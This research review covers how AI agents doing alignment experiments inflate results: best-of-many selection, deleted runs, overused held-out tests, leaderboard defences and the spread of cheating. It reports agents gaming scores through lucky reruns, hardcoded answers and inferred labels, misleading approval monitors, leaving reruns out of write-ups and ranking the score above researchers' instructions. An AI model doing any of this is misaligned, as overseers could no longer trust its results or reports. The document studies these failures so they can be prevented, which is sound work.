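*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) gives the clearest defect rates. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and told them to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. After discarding rewrites that timed out or failed to compile, they compared 3,538 rewrites with the originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. At least one output differed for 933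 rewrites (26%). The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and the programs' existing tests missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites.

These models are now old, and they rewrote each program in one attempt without being able to run it. Current agents can run tests and correct their mistakes, so they probably break simple programs less often. But the fault rate was highest for the longest programs in the study, and research code is usually even longer.

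Studies of agents in real projects are larger but provide less evidence about whether the code still behaves the same way. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 51,412 refactorings in 12,256 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents had made to Java projects. The most common were renaming a variable and changing its type. The team measured whether the code's structure improved, but not whether its behaviour stayed the same. Even a type change can affect a scoring script's results, because in many languages an answer stored as the text "1" doesn't equal the number 1.

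*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) reports that an agent asked to improve maintainability in general mostly made cosmetic edits, which usually preserved behaviour. When given specific targets, it attempted deeper restructuring, which was more likely to break something.

A rewrite can't be assumed safe just because human developers accepted it. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, found that developers merged 73.5% of 438 refactoring pull requests by agents. 129 of the merged requests introduced new code-quality warnings, though most such warnings were about style.

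The main fault in large refactorings is that agents leave them unfinished. Agents in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) often edited the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change, such as configuration files and test data. In an alignment experiment, an agent could update the script that scores the trained models but overlook a copy that scores the untrained model, which would produce the mismatch between the 70% and the 78%.

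Agents might also weaken the tests meant to catch such mistakes. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, across 391 Java projects. Among changes of similar size within the same project, those involving agents were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. Among modified tests, 0.79% lost all their explicit checks when agents were involved, compared with 0.49% otherwise. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some of the checks may have just moved to another file or function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

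Having an agent write new tests after each change isn't a reliable fix. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), the pass rate of model-written tests fell from 100% to 78.9% after edits that changed how the code looked but not what it did. Small edits that did change behaviour often went unnoticed, and an edit that drops unreadable replies can be just one line.

None of these studies measured how often an agent's rewrite changes the result of an experiment. Their rates come from short programs with exact answers, or from projects where developers had reviewed the changes, so they are a poor guide to the rate in alignment research. A team could easily measure its own rate by rescoring a fixed set of stored replies after every edit to the scoring code and counting how often an edit meant only as refactoring changes a verdict.

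## Keeping discarded results and counting attempts

A team can rescore old runs only if it still has them, and the agents in the invented experiment deleted most of their failures. Pruning means removing runs, branches or results from the working record or the report, where a branch is a series of attempts that develop one idea. If the agents delete a run, nobody can rescore it or even confirm that it happened. If they archive it, they move it out of their working folder, but the team can still get it back. If they only leave it out of the report, the files may be intact, but a reader has no reason to ask for them. Even a team that archives every run can publish only its best score, so the team also needs to disclose how many runs it made, which it can do even after deleting some of them. For example, it can report that it made 150 runs after deleting 140.

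Many deletions are harmless. A run that crashed because of a mistyped file name provides no evidence about sycophancy. Deleting trained models also saves a lot of space. At four gigabytes each, 150 models would fill 600 gigabytes, while the 200 replies from each run, at about two kilobytes each, take up less than half a megabyte. If the team deletes the models but keeps the replies, settings and scores, it can still rescore and count the runs, though it can no longer ask the models new questions.

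Pruning runs based on their scores changes what the remaining results mean. Suppose none of the 150 methods works, so every model has a true score of 70%, and the agents delete every run that scores below that. The remaining runs will average about 72.6%. Deleting crashed runs can have the same effect. If a method's training breaks down with nine random seeds out of ten and the tenth model scores 78%, keeping only that result hides the method's main weakness.

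### The best of 150 runs

Suppose the scoring script never changed, so dropped replies can't explain the 78%. Luck still could. A model's true score is its average over an unlimited supply of similar questions. If that is 70%, the standard error of its score on 200 questions is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

A single run would reach 78% by luck only about once in 140 tries. But the agents made 150 runs. If all the models are equally good and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one reaches 78% is about two in three. The expected best score is

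70 + 2.65 × 3.2 ≈ 78.5%,

where 2.65 is the average size of the largest of 150 random draws from a standard normal distribution. A search through 150 useless methods should therefore end with roughly the score that the agents reported. Even the best of ten runs would average about 75%.

In practice, the luck is partly shared, because all the models answer the same 200 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score rises, including the untrained model's, and the comparison between them hardly changes. Only noise that differs between runs can make a model wrongly appear to be the best.

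The team can estimate this noise from how often two runs disagree. If any two equally good runs disagree on a share *d* of *n* questions, the part of the noise that differs between runs has a standard error of √(*d* ÷ 2*n*). With disagreement on 10% of 200 questions, this is about 1.6 points, and the best of 150 runs would average about 74.2%. This kind of luck would be a poor explanation for a score of 78%. To measure *d*, the team needs the replies from the runs it discarded.

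If the methods also differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but its score still overstates how much better. If true quality varied between methods as much as the noise did, about half of the winner's lead over the average would be real.

### Fresh tests and corrections

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on the old questions and then score it once on new ones. Any luck it had on the old questions won't carry over, so a model with a true score of 70% should get about 70% on the new test. The new score is still noisy, but using 1,000 new questions would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. New questions test only the one trained model, so the team also has to train new models with different seeds to find out whether the method works.

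A test is no longer fresh once the team uses it to choose among methods again. If the team tries its ten best methods on the new questions and reports the highest score, that score is a best-of-ten result.

Without new questions, the team can demand a higher score. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of attempts. With a 5% rate, and a baseline known to be exactly 70%, a run on 200 questions has to reach these scores:

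| Attempts counted | Score needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 150 | 81% |

The 78% result falls short of the corrected threshold when all 150 attempts count, but it would pass if the agents deleted 145 runs and reported five. The correction is stricter than necessary when runs share questions. It also only helps a reader decide whether there was an improvement, and does not reduce the inflated estimate of eight points.

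### Anthropic's search across ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report searches of about this size in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the August 2026 study that supplied the real sycophancy experiment. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to repair a model with two to seven billion parameters. They shared a leaderboard and a forum, where each result appeared with a copy of its code.

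The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. A lucky result on a single benchmark was therefore not enough to win. The best methods closed these shares of the gap to a perfect score:

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
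| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

These counts add up to 1,660, but Chen and colleagues give a total of 1,601 methods elsewhere. The two totals may cover different things, such as proposals and completed attempts, which is a reason for any report to define what counts as an attempt before giving a total.

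The best evidence that the gains are more than luck comes from tests the agents never saw. On a held-out benchmark for each failure, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model all ten times. If the top methods were no better than the untrained models, that would happen about once in 1,000 times.

For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the highest held-out score. This made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, so they used another test, Petri, for the final check. In Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model, and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

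A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. On Petri's deception score, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. This pattern would appear if luck affected the rankings near the top, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and don't settle on an explanation.

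Testing on new but similar questions would not reveal every weakness. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks that agents normally worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Testing on new questions from the first benchmark would probably have confirmed the gain without showing how narrow it was.

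Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had far more attempts, with 162 methods for power seeking compared with one human idea, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

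In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is the best of many attempts on one test.

Chen and colleagues list several limits. They studied failures that already have public benchmarks or automated audits, so the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to check. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and the methods may damage abilities that nobody measured. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have better ideas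 than the 28 who took part.

### What the study's safeguards could prevent

Besides freezing each method's description before training, the system uses two monitors (AI models that check the agents' work). One reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The other compares the code with the frozen description, and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way or if the description omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run. If the agent makes any change to the approved code, the approval lapses, and the evaluator does not score the method until a monitor approves it again.

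These rules address the most common fault in *Into the Unknown*, a mismatch between the paper and its code. But they don't limit the number of attempts, so an agent can describe 150 attempts honestly and then highlight the most successful one.

After each search, another monitor read the agents' logs, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

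Approving exact code can't stop reruns, because a rerun uses the same code. The 39 cases include only those that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Repeating a run is good practice if the team reports the average. With independent noise of 3.2 points per run, averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, while reporting only the best of the five raises the expected score by 3.7 points. A log of the five runs would look the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to know how the team calculated the reported score. Agents in Wen and colleagues' earlier Anthropic study similarly selected favourable seeds.

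### Reruns that went into the final result

Cheating never reached a reported result in Anthropic's study, but it did in a later test by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises this test, InnovationEval, which checks whether agents can match a recent discovery that they have not read about. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

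On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the effect of reruns and allowed for the method's slower training. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its technique produced none.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its own write-up. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

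Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out in their account of the test that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Averaging over several datasets normally cancels some of the noise, because luck raises some results and lowers others. But if an agent picks its luckiest run on every dataset, the errors are all upward and the average stays inflated.

Kirgis and colleagues found in two case studies that agents don't always report selectively. The difference from InnovationEval may be partly due to the assignments, since a negative finding could answer an open research question in the case studies but could not count as success in InnovationEval. InnovationEval is the closer comparison for the invented experiment, because the agents there also had a score to beat.

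### Searching for a significant result

An agent can also make many attempts on the results of a single experiment by trying different analyses until one is statistically significant, which is called p-hacking. With 20 independent analyses and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev et al., 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to different groups of users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some users asked for it, for example by asking whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. The paper doesn't report how often the agent recommended p-hacking.

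The agent chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in its formal reports, and the reporting tool rejects any table or chart it can't link to a stored result. A p-hacked report could still pass all these checks, because tracing each number to its source doesn't show how many other numbers the agent looked at first.

Reading the finished report more carefully may not do much to reveal bias. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions. Independent AI reviewers approved the methods in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved the methods in 78%. Most of the analyses were defensible, but the bias could come from which ones an agent chose to run and report.

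Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, asked two agents to analyse the same US health survey, one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to show no link. Both succeeded with defensible choices. The first agent found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. Converted to the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

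The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. They seem to conflict partly because the second agent produced a less precise analysis and presented it as evidence of no link. Fa and Culjak told each agent what to find, so the example shows how easy selective analysis is but doesn't show how often agents do it unprompted.

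### Fixing the final test in advance

Preregistration means recording the question, measure, analysis and stopping rule before seeing the results, in a dated document that nobody can secretly change. It is meant to let readers distinguish a planned test from one chosen because it came out well.

The plan for the invented experiment could allow up to 150 runs and have the team choose the method that scores highest on the 200 questions. The team would then train three new models with that method and score them and the untrained model on 1,000 unused questions. The plan would count unreadable replies as wrong and define success as an average gain of at least five points. A vaguer plan, such as "measure whether sycophancy falls", would let the agents choose a favourable measure later.

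Preregistration needs to fix only the final test and can leave the search before it unrestricted. Exploration needs that freedom because researchers often learn what to measure only by looking at results, and an agent that had to follow its first plan would miss whatever it didn't expect. Daley and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that people looking for the cause of a problem may examine anything, but that a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration chosen before the experiment. They audit finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added later, and experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results.

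The final test also takes little compute in this example. Three half-hour training runs take 1.5 hours of chip time, or 2% of the 75 hours that the search takes. The objection is stronger when each run lasts for days, because a team may not have the resources for a separate confirmation. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to need runs this long. A team that can't run a confirmation can still publish its finding as exploratory. Fa and Culjak would go further, treating an agent's conclusions in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They also want each claim to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, since agents make such attempts easy to produce.

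None of these studies compared agents' research with and without preregistration, so they don't show whether it reduces false findings. The case for preregistration rests on cases like InnovationEval and on the fact that selecting from many attempts makes a false finding more likely.

### A register of every run

The team needs a run register, an append-only log with an entry for every run, because a preregistered plan doesn't show how many other plans the agents wrote. The program that launches the runs should create each entry before the run starts, because a log of only finished runs would leave out crashes. The entry would include the run's identifier, code hash, data and seed, the earlier run it builds on and the reason for trying it. The program would later add the score or the cause of failure, so the log would still have a record of the run if its model were deleted.

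The register also has to count every score that could influence the choice of winner. If an agent scores ten checkpoints from one training run and keeps the best, it has had ten chances to be lucky. The easiest place to count these scores is the evaluator. Chen and colleagues already use a separate evaluator that scores only approved code, and a similar one could add an entry to the register each time it returned a score. But it would miss tests that the agents built and scored themselves.

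The report should state how many runs the agents launched, how many finished and how many they scored. If they excluded any, it should state the rule they used and whether they chose it before seeing the scores. It should also state the spread of all scores, how the agents picked the winner, and the final test result. If luck explained the whole gain in the invented experiment, an honest summary might read: "We launched 150 runs and scored 141; nine crashed. The median score was 70% and the best was 78%. Three new models trained with the best method averaged 70.6% on 1,000 unused questions, against 70.1% for the untrained model."

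## Protecting the test from the agents scored on it

A run register counts the scores that an evaluator returns, but it doesn't stop agents from learning from those scores. In the invented sycophancy experiment, the agents saw 150 scores on the same 200 questions. Each one gave them a little information about how to do well on those questions, which they could use to find methods that raise the score without making the model less sycophantic.

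### Reward hacking and honest methods that don't travel

Suppose the user in the 200 questions always favours answer (A), and (A) is always wrong. A model trained never to choose (A) would easily score above the untrained model's 70% while remaining just as sycophantic. An agent that trained the model this way would be reward hacking, even if unintentionally, because the higher score would not reflect less sycophancy.

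An honest method, like a hack, can succeed on one dataset and fail on the next. For example, an agent might train the model to resist pressure on multiple-choice questions, and the model might do so but still give in during open conversation. On the original questions, only the honest method does what the score was meant to measure. But both may fail on a second dataset, so a poor result there doesn't show which one the agent used. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out how the method gets its score.

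In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this was clear from the code. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran occur in a noisy transcript of a recitation. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour. It could score its program on the same 258 recordings after every change, and the failure report included the correct answers.

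Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude 0.078, where a program that does nothing scores 2.0. But Codex's three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, and one program matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Claude's programs contained none. Fixed values in code aren't always a hack. A program may reasonably list the 14 letter sequences that open some chapters of the Quran, because they are the same for every reciter.

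The researchers then held back 107 recordings, told the agents about them, removed the right answers from the failure report and isolated each run from the others. Codex stopped memorising verses. It still tuned its programs closely to the recordings it could see, but this did little harm. Its average error on the held-back recordings was 0.085 for finding verses and dividing the transcript between them, against 0.121 for Claude. The study can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because they were made together and there were only three runs per agent.

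### Why a held-out test wears out

A held-out test gives a fair estimate of a method's performance as long as the method doesn't depend on the test questions. If an agent sees a score and changes its method in response, the new method depends on those questions even if they were kept secret, because the score carries information about the answers.

Suppose an agent has 51 worthless rules for answering 200 true-or-false questions. It tests each rule, reverses any that scores below 50%, and lets all 51 vote. After the reversals, the average rule scores about 52.8% on these questions, purely by luck. Voting adds up these small advantages, and the expected score of the combined method is

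Φ(√(2*k* ÷ π*n*)),

where *k* is the number of rules, *n* is the number of questions and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With *k* = 51 and *n* = 200, the square root is about 0.40 and the score about 66%. On new questions the method would score 50%. The best single rule would have scored only about 59%, so combining rules that the test favoured inflates the score more than picking the luckiest one.

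The same square root appears in an example by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They treat each score as the answer to a query, meaning a request for an average over the data, and ask how much data an evaluator needs to answer *m* queries with an error of at most τ. Leaving out constant factors, they give these results:

| How the agent chooses queries and the evaluator answers | Data needed | Increase in data from 100 to 10,000 queries |
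|---|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance, exact answers | log *m* ÷ τ² | 2 times |
| Each query may depend on earlier answers, exact answers | Proportional to *m* | 100 times |
| Each query may depend on earlier answers, random noise added | √*m* (log *m*)^(3/2) ÷ τ^(5/2) | 28 times |
| Queries adapt in only *r* rounds, answered by a special method | *r* log *m* ÷ τ² | 2 times, if *r* stays the same |

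Adding noise helps because it hides how any single question affected the answer. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which protects individual people's records in a similar way.

A year later, the team simulated an analyst following a common routine in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in both sets and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. All the data are random, so no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%, but this one scores more than 63% on the held-out set.

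Real competitions have often held up better than this. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had pointed to individual competitions where it was significant. Teams in the photo contest averaged about nine submissions each. A group of agents that makes 150 attempts in two days puts far more pressure on a test than one of those teams did.

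### Returning less information

An evaluator can keep a test reliable for more queries by revealing less about the held-out data. Under Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, the agent submits a method and the evaluator compares its scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, the evaluator returns only the training score, which the agent could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added. The evaluator can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

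The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With *k* submissions and *n* test questions, its error is at most of the order

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3),

while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(*k* ÷ *n*). No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* ÷ *n*). On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten but raise the Ladder's bound by only about 11%.

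In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is *s* ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the new submission and the best one on each question. If two models in the invented experiment disagreed on 10% of the 200 questions, the margin would be about 2.2 points. An agent whose method gained half a point would see the old score again, even if the gain was real.

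The Ladder's guarantee weakens if each participant gets a separate record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A research group could avoid this by running one Ladder for all its agents.

Reporting several metrics separately also gives agents more feedback they can use to overfit the test. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of metrics, up to a limit of about √*k*. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final one. The final model came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results for each task, and in 49% when it showed only new records in the overall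 score. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Using several metrics still helps because a trick that works on one may fail on another. An evaluator can combine them, as Chen and colleagues did with a geometric mean, and show the agents only the combined score.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

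Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study at Anthropic shows what agents do with unlimited feedback. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this problem, the researchers had a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) labeled which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and made many mistakes. The agents had to train the stronger student (Qwen3-4B-Base) to do nearly as well as it would have with correct labels.

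The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

In a hypothetical example where the teacher scored 60% and a correctly trained student scored 80%, a student scoring 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a different broad direction to explore, and the agents shared findings and code. Without assigned directions, nine agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower PGR.

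Some of the successful methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and achieved a PGR of 0.68.

The comparison was uneven because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their held-out test into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

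Better evidence comes from data that the agents had not worked on. The researchers applied two of the methods to checking mathematics answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker there. The second method is therefore legitimate rather than a hack, but it suits only some kinds of data.

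The researchers also tried one method, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise, so the experiment did not show that the method helps a production model. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's judgements well enough, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

### The hacks that nobody predicted

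The agents also raised their scores in ways that had little to do with learning from a weak teacher. They exploited patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem often being correct. They chose random seeds that happened to score well and inferred some hidden labels from the scores they received. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers therefore used only the chat data for the main search, because it was harder to exploit.

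Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

This is partly because some hacks hardly need feedback. An agent can run a program or look for patterns in the data without submitting anything. Limiting submissions also reduces the inflation only slowly. In the example with 51 worthless rules, a limit of 13 submissions would cut the expected score from 66% to 58%, so a quarter of the submissions would still produce half the false gain.

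### Three searches at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact also kept its test outside the agents' workspace. The system scored every submission and posted the result to a leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's submissions. Its researchers studied three tasks, which varied widely in how well a single score suited them.

In one search, the agents had to teach a model made-up groups of associated things, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing parts of a group. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the search had gone well, but one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor's. Another had decided that the public metric was uninformative and optimised directly against the held-out one. A third, described in an earlier section, had resubmitted near-duplicates to try for a lucky score.

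The team found these episodes by questioning copies of the agents during the search. An AI judge rated each copy's answer and the agent's behaviour from 0 (only the measurement matters) to 100 (only the intended outcome matters). A sudden drop in the rating showed the team where to look. The agents were surprisingly frank, but the team warns that a model could lie when questioned. The submissions are firmer evidence, since ten near-identical entries in a row are suspicious whatever the agent says.

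In another task, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they devised harder tests and used them to find methods that worked. Arcadia Impact calls this by far the most successful of the three searches. When the team repeated the search with one fewer agent, the new group also noticed that scores had reached the maximum and built harder tests.

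The team's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. This fits the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents with no score to beat often abandoned their own best claims. But Arcadia Impact did not try the same task with a metric that could still improve, so this task may just have suited agents better than the other tasks did.

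In the last task, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community by spreading its opinions. An AI model graded the posts. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy, and they all ended up resubmitting the same post until it happened to get a higher grade. The researchers told them to do better research, but the agents gave priority to their original instruction, which was to maximise the score.

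A repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions produced much the same result. One agent that restarted with a fresh context began collecting real data, but it went back to pursuing a higher score when it lost first place. Arcadia Impact adds that asking for only one side of an argument may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

### How cheating spreads between agents

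All of these teams let agents see one another's work, so agents can copy a hack that scores well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that only an incorrect program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the test as faulty.

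Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that told the team that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Seeing an accepted cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that found one in the team's record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

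Two explanations are plausible, and both may be right. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. A visible cheat also gives them working code for a test that no correct program can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. Warnings were less effective if they came after the system had accepted the cheat. In a smaller experiment, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was still unlabelled.

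Cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. In a continuing conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting new sessions may therefore limit the spread. A fresh context also briefly returned one of Arcadia Impact's agents to real research.

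These rates don't transfer directly to alignment research. Every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

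### Which protections would have worked

The most basic protection is to keep the evaluator and logs outside the agents' workspace. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from the workspace and stored the important logs elsewhere so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident. Doing the same would have saved the failed runs in the invented experiment. This separation didn't prevent hacks that used the returned scores, and Arcadia Impact's agents also exploited a test they couldn't open.

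Each run's workspace must also be closed to other runs. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' study, a Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished program through their shared version history, and Claude runs twice saved notes for "future runs" in their own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected results and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project. Agents working as a team can't be isolated this completely without losing the benefit of sharing. Wen and colleagues got the best results when each agent could browse all the others' findings.

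A compromise is to share work only after it has passed a check that the agents can't see. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only once it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this. A leaderboard could similarly rescore each leading method with new seeds before posting it, which would remove most of the reward for resubmitting unchanged work.

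Several metrics would have helped against a trick that exploits one benchmark. They would have helped less in the case described in Arcadia Impact's blog post, where the same AI model graded every quality and the agents exploited the noise in its grades.

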